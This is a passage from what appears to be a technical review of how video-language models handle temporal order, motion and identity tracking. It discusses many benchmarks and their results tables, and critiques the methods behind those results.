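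LongVA was then trained on text alone. The examples were sequences of image captions, with unrelated captions mixed in, followed by questions about their order, the changes between them, or what came at the beginning, middle or end. The table gives the results on TempCompass, a benchmark of basic temporal questions.

| Model | Action | Direction | Speed | Order | Attribute change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
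| LongVA-7B | 92.3 | 37.3 | 42.0 | 54.3 | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| LongVA-7B after text-only training | 90.8 | 39.7 | 41.6 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2 | 52.8 | 52.1 | 73.2 | 78.5 | 71.0 |

The average rose by 5.3 points without any new video. In a separate comparison, exercises about order raised the order score to 63.6 with captions but only to 55.3 with the original images, which again suggests that the language model was the part that needed training. On Video-MME, a general benchmark, a larger version of the training raised the temporal reasoning score from 37.3 to 49.7.

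But nearly all of the gain on TempCompass came from order and attribute change, which a sequence of captions expresses well. Speed did not improve, and direction improved by only 2.4 points. It would be hard to learn how fast something moves from descriptions of still pictures.

The diagnosis was also based on two small language models, and the much better results from larger ones suggest that the weakness on captions was already disappearing in 2024. A later test called VSTAT led to the opposite conclusion about where the failures lie.

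### Learning to find events from text alone

LongVA could already process images before its text-only training. In *Grounding in the Dark*, Mishra, Sternig and colleagues (2026) instead started with Qwen3-8B, a language model with no visual training, and taught it temporal localisation from text. Their 134,000 training examples describe imaginary videos in up to 100 steps. A text encoder turns each description into a single vector, and the language model learns to give the steps at which an event starts and ends.

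At test time, real frames replace the descriptions. The image encoder paired with the text encoder turns each frame into a vector, which the language model processes without further training. This should work if the two encoders give a picture and its description interchangeable vectors. Both encoders come from LLM2CLIP, which, like CLIP, is trained to give matching pictures and text similar vectors.

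On written sequences, the average overlap between predicted and true time spans was 61.5 out of 100. On real videos, it fell to 5.0 on the Charades-STA benchmark and 11.1 on QV-Highlights. The language model had learned to locate events in a sequence, but it could do little with vectors that came from pictures. These vectors matched text vectors closely enough for searching images by caption, but not for locating events in video.

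Mishra and colleagues recovered part of the loss by replacing each frame's vector with an average of text vectors. They made a bank of 200,000 vectors for separate nouns, verbs and short phrases such as "sitting". For each frame, the system finds the nearest entries and gives the language model their average. Single concepts worked better than whole captions. With captions, a frame of a woman on a chair may match "a woman is sitting on a chair and working at a table", which adds a table that isn't there.

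This raised the scores to 14.5 on Charades-STA and 20.7 on QV-Highlights. Models trained on video have scored up to 36.8 on Charades-STA, although the testing procedures differed. The method also used a small amount of video supervision, because Mishra and colleagues used labelled videos from each benchmark to choose how many entries to average.

So skill with text transfers to video, but poorly when the language model hasn't been trained to interpret visual features. The test was severe because a single vector had to represent an entire frame. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a good language model can do the rest once an encoder has processed the frames.

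### The benchmarks may not require watching

The main objection to this view is that the benchmarks behind it include questions a model can answer without the video. A correct answer to such a question does not show whether general visual features are enough. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered up to 50 per cent of the questions in both Video-MME and NExT-QA without the video. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on Video-MME, which has four options per question, and 20 per cent on NExT-QA, which has five. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), lists the usual checks for such shortcuts, which include giving a model only the text, only one frame, or the frames in the wrong order.

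*Video-Oasis* (Lim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) applied checks of this kind to 24,416 questions from 14 benchmarks and found that models could solve 54 per cent of them without visual input or without temporal context. One question gives the prices of some inherited shares and the tax rate, then asks how much tax the heir owes. Another asks about the weather, which is visible in a single frame.

The 54 per cent therefore includes questions that need a picture but not a sequence. Lim and colleagues also count a question as a shortcut if a model can answer it from captions. A supporter of caption-based systems could reasonably object that something had to process the video to write the captions. The figure is a fair measure of how little these benchmarks test the order of events, but it overstates how often a model can ignore the video entirely.

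Most models did badly on the remaining 11,332 questions. Random guessing would score 25.6 per cent. GPT-4o scored 27.5, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 33.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.7. Having Qwen3-VL write out its reasoning before answering raised its score by only 0.8 points. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead suggests that stronger models would do better.

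The filtering itself probably lowers the scores. If a test had 1,000 four-option questions, all too hard for every model, guessing without the video would get about 250 right, and the filter would remove those 250 as shortcuts. A model that later made the same guesses would get none of the remaining 750 right. The effect is smaller with real models because they don't all guess alike, but there are signs of it on questions about a video's overall story, where several models scored between 18 and 24 per cent, below the overall chance level. A score near 25 per cent on these questions is therefore weaker evidence of blindness than it would be on an unfiltered test.

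NExT-GQA extends NExT-QA by labeling the segment of video that contains the evidence for each answer. Tests with it showed that models often give the right answer with the wrong visual evidence. Video-MME-v2 scores related questions in groups, so a correct answer counts for less if the model gets others in the group wrong.

Lim and colleagues also tested what was missing on the harder questions by telling Eagle2.5, an 8-billion-parameter model, which part of the video to use. Its score rose from 35.0 to 50.8 per cent on 1,060 questions that had passed the filter, compared with a rise from 78.0 to 80.8 on 1,885 shortcut questions. On questions about events and changes, it rose from 40.5 to 61.3. This supports the case for general features, because the model could answer many more questions once it had the right frames, without any boxes. The score on questions about where things were in relation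 to one another rose much less, from 22.9 to 27.5, so finding the right moment was apparently not enough for those.

### What remains on questions that need the video

The best reply to the objection uses tests that are hard to pass without watching the video. V-JEPA 2's lead on MVP is one example. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) provide a stronger one in *V-JEPA-LM*, where they connected V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2, to several language models. They first trained a model with the usual captions and questions, then gave it 540 three-choice questions about relative speed. A probe could read the answer from the encoder's features 86.7 per cent of the time, and from the connector's output 83.5 per cent of the time, but the model itself scored 33.7 per cent, which is about chance.

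The information had reached the language model, but the model did not use it. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the training data. A caption names a few things in a clip, and a model can usually predict those without using speed or direction. They therefore made new examples by altering existing videos. For example, a clip of someone closing a rice cooker shows someone opening it when played backwards. Both versions contain the same person, kitchen and cooker, so only the direction of the change separates the two answers. They made other examples by changing a clip's speed, mirroring it, or joining it to another clip.

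These examples made up about 6 per cent of the training data and raised the score on the speed questions to 92.8 per cent. A model with the image encoder SigLIP scored only 34.8 per cent after the same extra training, so the examples were no use without an encoder that represented motion in a suitable form. To check that the finished model was using information about speed, Kim and colleagues removed eight directions associated with speed from its visual tokens. Accuracy on one set of speed questions fell from 98.9 to 65.7 per cent, while accuracy on NExT-QA fell by less than a point. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it ties a particular part of the features to the model's answers.

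The next table compares their 4-billion-parameter model with two open models of the same size. On MVP and Vinoground, a model must get both halves of a pair right, which would happen 25 per cent of the time with random guessing between two options. Vinoground tests whether a model can match captions to videos, and videos to captions, when the videos differ in their order of events.

| Model | MVP | Vinoground, text | Vinoground, video | TOMATO | Perception Test | NExT-QA |
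|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA-LM 4B | 58.1 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 53.5 | 78.2 | 79.3 |
| Molmo2-4B | 45.4 | 48.2 | 33.8 | 36.5 | 81.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.6 | 47.6 | 31.0 | 36.3 | 72.0 | 80.9 |

V-JEPA-LM receives frames and a question, with no boxes or tracks. It still beat Molmo2, which can write out the paths of objects, by a wide margin on the tests that depend on change, though Molmo2 was better on Perception Test and NExT-QA. General features therefore work better on these demanding questions about change than critics might expect, provided that training encourages the model to use what the encoder represents.

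Some of the margin comes from the training data, because Kim and colleagues trained their model on reversed clips, altered speeds and changed sequences, and these benchmarks test similar distinctions. The results are also uneven, since a larger version with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored only 38.6 on the video half of Vinoground. But the model handled speed ratios and combinations it had not seen in training, so it had learned more than a fixed set of answers.

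These tests rarely require a model to keep several similar objects apart. Reversing or speeding up a clip changes the motion of everything in it, and a model can detect that without tracking which object is which. V-JEPA-LM also uses only 32 tokens per frame, less than half as many as Molmo2. It could learn to distinguish a shell game played forwards from one played backwards without being able to identify which cup hides the ball.

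## The view that models recognise objects but miss change over time

The third view is that video-language models are good at recognising what is in each frame but poor at detecting what changes between frames. For example, a model can reasonably guess "someone is chopping an onion" from a kitchen, a knife and half an onion, without detecting whether the knife moves. On this view, the models lack sensitivity to order, motion and duration.

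If video-language models recognise objects but miss change over time, better object recognition alone would not improve their temporal reasoning and might make it worse. Training strengthens whatever cues lead to correct answers. The more reliably a model recognises objects such as a knife and an onion, the more questions it can answer from one frame, and the less it gains from learning about movement. This reduced gain is a prediction about training, but most of the evidence for the view comes from tests of models that have already been trained.

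*MoHallBench* (2026) reports a simple case of the pattern. In one of its tasks, the open model InternVL3 scored 83.6 per cent when asked about a movement that took place and 38.7 per cent when asked about one that didn't. A tendency to answer yes would produce the same gap, but models with little of that tendency also gave unreliable answers on the benchmark.

### Shapes that only motion reveals

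In *Time Blindness* (2025), Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues present SpookyBench, a benchmark of videos whose individual frames contain nothing recognisable. The benchmark appeared at the CVPR conference in 2026. To make each video, they fill the outline of a word or an object with one pattern of random black and white speckles and the area outside it with another. They then slide the two patterns in opposite directions while the outline stays still. At time t, a pixel at height y takes its value from height y + vt of the first pattern if it is inside the outline, and from height y − vt of the second if it is outside, where v is the speed.

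Each frame on its own is uniform noise. People see a shape only while the video plays, because they group the speckles that move together.

SpookyBench has 210 videos of words, 184 of objects and 57 of moving scenes. Six people named the content correctly about 98 per cent of the time. All 29 models scored 0 per cent, with or without instructions to reason step by step. The open models ranged from 2 billion to 78 billion parameters, and the newest of the 29 were Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

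A score of zero could mean that the models cannot interpret motion, or that the motion never reaches the language model. Sparse sampling alone would remove it. In a separate experiment, people scored 95.6 per cent at 30 frames per second, 59.4 at 10, 12.8 at 5 and zero at 1, so a model that samples one frame per second receives a video that people cannot read either. But when Upadhyay and colleagues gave four models up to 30 frames per second, the models still scored zero.

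The encoder may remove the signal too. The speckles are one to three pixels wide in a frame 960 pixels across. Shrinking the frame to 378 pixels, as Molmo2 does, would leave them between 0.4 and 1.2 pixels wide and blur them together. In models that merge frames in pairs, the inside and outside of the shape also look alike, because summing two frames of noise produces the same vertical streaks whether the noise moves up or down. Merging can't explain every failure, because in the moving scenes part of the noise stands still and should look different in the sum, yet the models scored zero on those as well.

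Upadhyay and colleagues then used a standard algorithm to find where the direction of motion changes and drew those boundaries on the frames. Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose from zero to 51.5 per cent and GPT-4o's to 59.1. The models can name the shape once it is visible in a single frame, so they fail at the earlier step of finding the shape from motion.

Two models fine-tuned on 400 of the SpookyBench videos still scored zero on the rest, and Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the fault is in the architecture. They also trained two visual encoders, DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, just to detect whether a clip contained a hidden shape, and both stayed at chance. They attribute this to the encoders working on individual frames. That explanation fits DINOv3, but V-JEPA 2 processes whole clips and does well on other tests of motion. Perhaps V-JEPA 2 loses the fine speckles, or needs more than a few hundred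 examples. SpookyBench shows that current systems miss one unusual kind of signal, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary videos, in which objects are visible in every frame and their positions change.

### Pairs of videos with opposite answers

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TimeBlind*, used ordinary-looking videos, about eight seconds long on average. Each of their 600 test items has two videos with the same people, objects and background that differ only in how something happens over time. Two questions go with each pair, and the correct answer to each question is different for the two videos. In one pair, a girl walks through a park and gradually speeds up or slows down:

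| Question | Video in which she speeds up | Video in which she slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Does the girl gradually speed up? | Yes | No |
| Does the girl gradually slow down? | No | Yes |

A model gets credit for an item only if all four answers are right. A model that always answers yes gets two right and earns no credit, and so does one that answers as if the girl were speeding up in both videos. Random guessing would earn credit on one item in sixteen, or 6.3 per cent. The table shows the share of single answers that were correct, then the share of items with all four correct, at different sampling rates.

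| | Single answers, 1 frame per second | All four, 1 frame per second | All four, 5 frames per second | All four, 10 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 48.2 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5 | 77.3 | 46.3 | 51.0 | 49.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 68.7 | 31.2 | 31.7 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.9 | 25.8 | 35.0 | 26.5 |

The identical human scores suggest that people were tested only once, on the full videos. If so, the comparison at one frame per second is unfair to the models. For example, in another pair of videos, a person shakes a cup in one and holds it still in the other. If the cup swings back and forth once a second, frames taken a second apart show it in the same place each time. Sampling five times as often raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 8 points but left it far below the human score, and sampling ten times as often removed most of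 the gain.

The scoring rule, which requires all four answers to be right, also makes the models look worse than their accuracy on single answers does. If GPT-5 got each answer right 77.3 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all four right only 36 per cent of the time. Its actual score of 46.3 per cent can therefore be explained without any special failure on pairs. But GPT-5 still gets nearly a quarter of these simple questions wrong, so it is far from reliable.

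GPT-5 used the order of the frames, so the strong form of the view, that models ignore time altogether, is wrong about GPT-5. When Li, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the frames, its score for all four answers fell from 46.3 to 3.0 per cent, and it scored 4.5 per cent with a single frame. A model that relied only on what individual frames show would have scored almost the same after shuffling.

The weaker form of this view fits the results by category. GPT-5 scored 58.3 per cent on questions about which action took place or which state changed, but 32.4 per cent on questions about attributes such as the speed, force and size of a movement. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.5 and 37.3 per cent on the same two categories, and Molmo2-8B scored 55.4 and 18.6 per cent. More reasoning before answering raised GPT-5's score by only 3.3 points on a subset of the items, but raised Qwen3-VL-235B's by 10.5.

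### Two frames in the wrong order

*What's the Catch?* (Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, 2026) tests something simpler than describing a change. Its benchmark, TimeCatch, shows a model four to eight frames, usually a second or more apart, and asks whether two neighbouring frames have been swapped, as they have in half of the cases. In a swapped sequence, a ball rolling from left to right jumps ahead, goes back and jumps ahead again. In a control task, random noise replaces one frame and the model has to detect it.

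The frames come from CLEVRER's colliding objects, a second set of simulated collisions, driving footage and competitive diving. The five open models had up to about 8 billion parameters and included Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Their best score on any of the four sets was 57.4 per cent for detecting swaps, where guessing gives 50, and 99.6 per cent for detecting noise. On a smaller sample, people detected 75.0 to 91.7 per cent of swaps, depending on the set.

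Hradil and Sánchez Villegas argue that poor perception of the frames does not fully explain these failures. The noise task shows that the models attend to the frames and can pick out an odd one. Qwen3-VL-8B also stayed near chance even when the two swapped frames looked very different. When told that a swap had occurred and asked where, it tended to name the second position wherever the swap was, which suggests that it was guessing rather than narrowly missing the right position.

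The argument does not fully rule out a failure of perception. A model can spot a frame of noise without perceiving where anything is in the other frames, and Hradil and Sánchez Villegas acknowledge that the two tasks aren't equally difficult. Their measure of visual difference between two frames covers the whole picture, so a large difference could come from the road going past a car rather than from anything that reveals the order. A stricter control would have the model locate the ball in each frame separately. If the model located it correctly and still missed the swap, poor perception would no longer be a plausible explanation.

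Larger versions of Qwen3-VL did better at detecting swaps, especially between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, but improved less at locating them. Written reasoning helped on some sets and hurt on others.

### Signals that are missing and signals that lose out

Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, try to establish where models lose information about change. They distinguish two kinds of failure. In the first, the model never encodes the signal, so later stages cannot recover it. In the second, the model encodes the signal but a prior expectation overrides it, and changing the language model might fix that.

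Sethuraman and colleagues' benchmark, REVEAL, has five tests, each built so that the obvious shortcut gives the wrong answer. They ran the tests on up to 12 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually the best. The human scores come from small subsets.

| Test | Task | People (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera motion | Name one of six camera movements (chance is 16.7) | 98 | 24.3 |
| Cross-frame integration | Still answer correctly when each frame shows only a fifth of the picture | 97 | 11 |
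| Sycophancy | Reject a false claim from a user who professes to be an expert (chance is 50) | 89.6 | 78.9 |
| Language shortcuts | Give the order of cooking steps in a video with the steps rearranged | 94.9 | 69.1 |
| Temporal expectation | Notice shuffled frames, missing seconds or mixed scenes | 97.0 | 30.6 |

Sethuraman and colleagues attribute failures on the first two tests to missing signals and failures on the other three to overridden signals. The last test most closely matches the view that recognition and sensitivity to change are separate abilities. On that test, the score for noticing inserted objects, altered colours and other oddities within the picture rose from 19.3 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 56.2 per cent for the 72-billion-parameter version. The score for noticing oddities in time barely changed, going from 2.9 to 2.8 per cent.

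The evidence from inside models comes from Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, since nobody can inspect Gemini or GPT-5 outside the companies that built them. A probe trained to recognise four camera movements scored 39.3 per cent on the encoder's features and between 32 and 37 per cent at every later stage. Guessing would score 25 per cent. The encoder therefore captures some information about camera motion, but the signal is weak from the start. A more flexible probe might find more.

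The design of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder suggests that the model has difficulty combining information across frames. It merges frames in pairs by something close to averaging, then allows no attention between pairs. Sethuraman and colleagues tested the effect by cutting a picture into quarters and showing them either one after another or together in one frame. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40 per cent of questions correctly when the quarters were shown in sequence and 76 per cent when they were shown together. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4 and 48 per cent, and people scored 84 and 96 per cent. The contents were the same in both cases, so the difficulty lay in combining them over time.

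The evidence that a language model's expectations override the visual signal is less conclusive. When shown a video of a burning candle in reverse, a model may describe the candle melting as usual. A probe distinguished forward from reversed clips 73.1 per cent of the time using the encoder's features, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Inside the language model, the probe's accuracy was 67.9 per cent at layer 9 and 51.4 per cent at layer 18. Sethuraman and colleagues infer that the language model's expectations override the signal. But in the language model their probe read only the last visual token, so it would have missed the information if later layers had moved it to the question's tokens.

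For the other two tests, Sethuraman and colleagues found that a misleading prompt reduced the language model's attention to the video, mostly in the late layers. When the prompt was strongly worded, replacing the video with noise hardly changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's predictions. These results fit the idea of an override, but they note that attention alone cannot establish a cause. They also did not run a matching test with true claims, so a general tendency to agree could account for some of the sycophancy.

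*Before It Fades* (2026) offers more direct support for the idea that models contain some of the information about time but underuse it. Its method strengthens a model's representations of time while it answers, with no further training. This improved three models, mainly on questions about direction and the order of events.

### The same encoder with two different results

*Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether encoders distinguish forward from reversed clips, but Qwen2.5-VL's encoder scored 50.7 per cent, compared with 73.1 in REVEAL. The two studies used different videos, but their different probes probably explain most of the gap. The probe in *Tracing the Arrow of Time* sums all the tokens, weighted by content, not position. Reversing a clip gives this probe nearly the same tokens in a different order, so the sum barely changes. DINOv2 encodes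 each frame separately, so its sum doesn't change at all and it had to score exactly 50.0 per cent. REVEAL's probe received the encoder's features as a sequence, so the probe itself could compare early frames with late ones.

Both results can therefore be right. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder represents the candle as tall in one frame and short in another, but the language model has to compare the two. So whether the change counts as "encoded" depends on how much of that comparison the probe can do itself.

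Other encoders make the comparison themselves. On the same test as Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, V-JEPA reached 88.8 per cent, close to the human score of 89.2. The video encoder InternVideo2 scored 81.1 after training on video alone, but 49.5 after further training to match videos with text. Of the results in these experiments, this drop comes closest to the harm that the view predicts, and it fits Kim and colleagues' point that captions depend little on motion. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) found a similar contrast. The features of a clip and its reverse had a similarity of 0.37 in V-JEPA 2 and 0.85 in VideoPrism, a contrastive encoder, which learns by matching related examples.

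Han and colleagues found that the connector can also lose the signal. A complete model built on InternVideo2, whose connector condenses the video with a fixed set of learned queries, scored 50.0 per cent even after training on the task. They replaced the connector with a simpler one and compared two ways of dividing the same number of tokens. Keeping all 16 time steps with little spatial detail gave 92.0 per cent, while keeping four time steps with more detail gave 78.8. Their best model reached 98.1, above the human score. Gains on other tests were uneven, at up to 6.0 points on another test of direction and 1.3 on TVBench, which covers a wider range of questions about time.

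### Seeing change and knowing what changed

Critics of this view can reply that seeing a change often requires knowing which object changed. After a swap in the shell game, three identical cups stand in the same three places as before, so the whole frames look the same. Only the positions of the individual cups have changed, and a model that cannot match cups across frames will appear to miss the change.

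Other changes can be detected without tracking identity. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) includes a reversed clip of two men arm-wrestling. Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognised the contest but missed the reversal, while Gemini 2.5 Pro detected that one man's arm started almost pinned to the table and then rose. A viewer can spot the reversal without knowing whose arm it is, but would have to tell the men apart to say who was losing.

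Recognising objects can also depend on perceiving motion. *GenMatter* (2026) models how people pick out objects in displays of moving dots, where motion reveals the objects. A segmentation system that also uses motion had almost no correlation with the human judgments. A model that is insensitive to motion may therefore miss objects as well as changes.

REVEAL's camera test best separates recognising objects from detecting change. The whole picture shifts or expands, so a model can identify the movement without following any particular object, yet the models still did badly. SpookyBench has no object to identify until motion reveals one, but the encoder may destroy the motion information before the model can use it. TimeBlind includes some questions that mainly test change and others that also require tracking which object is which. In one, the girl in the park can't be confused with anyone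 else, so an error about her speed is an error about change. Another asks whether a person holds a cup longer than a book, which requires linking each duration to the right object. Li, Zhao and colleagues don't report separate results for the two kinds of question.

TimeCatch also tests object grounding and temporal reasoning together. In the collision videos, detecting a swap can require following one object among several. A diver is much harder to confuse with anything else, yet no model exceeded 57.4 per cent on the diving clips either, so mistaken identity probably does not explain all of the failures. Measuring how many it does explain would require testing the same movement with one object, several different objects and several identical ones.

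### Newer models

No scores have been published on these four benchmarks for the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent evidence comes from open models on a different test. *Watch, Don't Glance* (Hanif, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses generated videos of gears, liquids, hidden objects, chess moves and other changing scenes, with answers computed from the simulations. Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, did best with 55.6 per cent. Always choosing the most common answer letter for each type of question would score 28.1 per cent.

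Hanif and colleagues repeated some questions with only the final frame. When they adjusted for that baseline, three of five models lost 14 to 15 points. Shuffling the frames lowered the scores of the two strongest models they tested this way by about 10 points. These models use both motion and order, as GPT-5 does on TimeBlind.

The models did much worse on questions that went beyond what happened in the clip. Eight of the eleven were within 6 adjusted points of the baseline when asked what would have happened if something had been different. None reliably detected an illegal chess move or water flowing where it couldn't. Some almost always answered that nothing was wrong, and others raised many false alarms. Hanif and colleagues turned off written reasoning where they could and limited each answer to 16 tokens, so the scores may understate what the models can do when they can reason before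 answering.

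## Whether models tie actions to the right person and object

A model that perceives a change still has to attribute it to the right person and object. Suppose a film shows Anna pouring coffee into a white cup in the kitchen. The film cuts to Beth in the next room, who drinks from her own white cup and leaves it on the windowsill. It then cuts back to Anna, who now has her coat on. She puts her own cup in the sink and fills Beth's with water. Someone then asks the model, "Anna poured herself a coffee. What did she do with the cup afterwards?"

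The correct answer is that she put it in the sink. To reach it, a model has to find the right woman, the right cup and the right action. It also has to recognise the woman in the coat as the one who poured the coffee, and the cuts mean that it can't do this by following her movements. One wrong link is enough to spoil the answer:

| Mistake | Answer it leads to |
|---|---|
| Takes Beth for Anna | She left it on the windowsill |
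| Takes Beth's cup for Anna's | She filled it with water |
| Takes putting down for picking up | She took it out of the sink |
| Fails to recognise Anna in her coat | She did nothing more with it |

If a model made each of these four links correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right only 66 per cent of the time. It could still answer more than 66 per cent of questions correctly, because a wrong link doesn't always change the answer. If Beth had put her cup in the sink too, a model that confused the two women would still have answered correctly. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model followed the right person.

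### Following a named character

*Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows the right person by changing the name in the question. The questions come from InfiniBench, a benchmark of very long videos. Each asks in what order a named character changes outfits during a television episode and gives five options, including "I don't know". The main set has 129 questions about 20 episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*, a sitcom with four men and three women in its main cast.

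Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters received 16 evenly spaced frames per episode. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger closed model, received the whole video. The table gives their scores on the multiple-choice questions and on a smaller set where they had to describe the outfits in their own words.

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Multiple choice, black frames (%) | Own words (%) | Fully correct in own words |
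|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 23.3 | 16.3 | 2.9 | 0 of 52 |
| InternVL2-8B | 38.0 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 0 of 47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.2 | 25.6 | 19.2 | 0 of 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2 | not tested | 49.0 | 14 of 52 |

Guessing would score 20 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. InternVL2 scored 19 points higher with the video than with black frames, so it was using something in the video. To test whether models used the character's identity, Al-Ratrout and colleagues changed the name in each question to another main character's and kept the video and options the same. Different characters usually wear different clothes, so a model that followed the named person should usually change its answer. The next table shows how often the open models changed their answers, in 124 swaps for each of three shows. The last two columns split the *Big Bang Theory* swaps by whether the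 new character had the same gender as the old one.

| Model | *Big Bang Theory* | *Friends* | *Castle* | Same gender | Different gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 13.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 20.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 26.6 | 12.1 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.6 | 16.9 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 43.1 |

The models changed their answers only 4 to 31 per cent of the time. They did so much more often when the new character had a different gender. Al-Ratrout and colleagues conclude that the models detect gender but can't distinguish individuals of the same gender.

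Swapping the character is not a decisive test, because the options may not include the new character's actual sequence of outfits. A viewer who understood the video perfectly could then choose "I don't know", but these models chose it for fewer than 9 per cent of the original questions, so a model that recognised the new character and found no matching option might have kept its old answer. If the options all list the original character's clothes in different orders, a model can also look for those clothes and ignore the name.

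The gender effect might not come from the video. An option that mentions a dress fits Penny better than Howard, and a language model can infer that from the text alone. LLaVA's low figures are the hardest to interpret, because it answered A to 70 per cent of the questions, so its answers could not change much.

Answers in the models' own words avoid most of these problems, and the open models did even worse on them. None of their 151 answers was fully correct. Claude, another AI model, graded the answers as right, half right or wrong. A person who regraded 20 of them disagreed with Claude only on whether some were half right or wrong, so the count of fully correct answers is probably reliable. Most of LLaVA's and InternVL2's errors involved outfits that were not in the reference answer, which covers only the named character. Some of these may have been real clothes worn by someone else.

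This version of the task is also harder, since a fully correct answer has to include every outfit. With 16 frames for a 19-minute episode, the models got one frame every 73 seconds and could have missed some outfits altogether. Al-Ratrout and colleagues checked this on the multiple-choice questions by giving the models one hand-picked frame from each period in which the annotators had marked an outfit. The effect depended on the length of the episodes:

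| Show | Time between evenly spaced frames | Change in accuracy with hand-picked frames (points) |
|---|---|---|
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 73 seconds | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| *Friends* | 92 seconds | +1.2 to +7.2 |
| *Castle* | 155 seconds | +9.7 to +20.4 |

Hand-picked frames helped a lot only on *Castle*, where evenly spaced frames often didn't show the outfits. On *The Big Bang Theory*, evenly spaced frames already showed most of the outfits, but the models still did badly.

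Subtitles didn't help either. They lowered the three scores by 0.8 to 2.3 points, which is within the noise. But Al-Ratrout and colleagues limited the subtitles to 4,000 characters, probably only a few minutes of dialogue, so the models may not have received the lines that would have identified people.

Gemini did much better than the open models, and its errors were more often partly right descriptions than invented ones. It answered every question correctly for one of the 20 episodes, which is about as many as a model with its average score would get by chance with six or seven questions per episode. It is unclear whether Gemini follows the named character, because the budget ran out after 23 usable name swaps. The study appeared in July 2026, but all four models date from 2024 and 2025, so it provides little evidence about the strongest current models.

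When a question names a character, the model also has to know whom the name refers to. It might follow a man through the whole episode and still fail because it doesn't know that he is Sheldon. *I Seek You in Videos* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the model a reference picture of the person with each of its 1,377 questions. Open and closed models still struggled, especially when they had to match the person across different kinds of images or follow them for a long time. This suggests that not knowing the names is only part of the difficulty.

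The same problem arises in captioning when a model has to make clear that a man in one scene also appeared in an earlier one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the ID-Matching Challenge in Long Video Captioning*, found that models including GPT-4o matched people better when they made more use of the images and described each person in more detail. This suggests that the models' usual captions understate how well they can match people.

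### Several people in one scene

Even without cuts, a model can attribute an action to the wrong person in a crowded scene. *FineBench* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 199,420 four-option questions about 64 film clips, each 15 minutes long. The clips come from AVA, a dataset whose annotators drew boxes around people and labelled their actions at one-second intervals.

A program generated the questions by filling in templates with these labels, without using a language model that might invent details. The program used the boxes to refer to people by position, as in "How is the second person from the left interacting with the object?" The wrong options are similar actions where possible, so a question about someone waving might also offer clapping and shaking hands.

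Faure and colleagues tested 15 models. Eleven open models answered the full set, while four closed models answered 20,143 questions about seven of the clips. These are the results for six of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Movement | Interaction between people | Object manipulation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (seven clips) | 75.9 | 75.3 | 85.3 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (seven clips) | 75.9 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 75.2 |
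| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.7 | 63.8 | 73.9 | 68.8 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 66.8 | 62.1 | 78.1 | 67.1 |
| BLIP-3-4B | 34.3 | 58.6 | 64.9 | 48.2 |
| InternVL-2.5-1B | 33.8 | 40.2 | 79.6 | 44.1 |

Models were less accurate when the scene had more people. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 71.7 per cent with two people and 53.4 per cent with ten or more. InternVL-2.5-1B fell from 53.7 per cent at its best to 26.9 per cent, close to the chance level of 25. Faure and colleagues attribute the decline to difficulty in locating the right person and telling people apart. It could also come from people in a crowd being smaller and more often hidden, or from the counting needed to find, for example, the sixth person from the left.

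*CrossHOI-Bench* (Lei, Wang and Tan, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models confuse people who are near each other, although it uses still images instead of video. Its main test has 1,274 photographs, each with four possible actions. More than one action can be right, and the wrong options often include something a nearby person is doing. For one photograph, Qwen2.5-VL-32B described a player blocking a ball as throwing it.

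Across five models, 20 to 25 per cent of wrong predictions attributed a neighbour's action to the target person. The share may differ in everyday use, because Lei and colleagues deliberately put neighbours' actions among the options. Most errors had other causes. For example, a model might label a surfer as jumping but omit that she was also holding the board.

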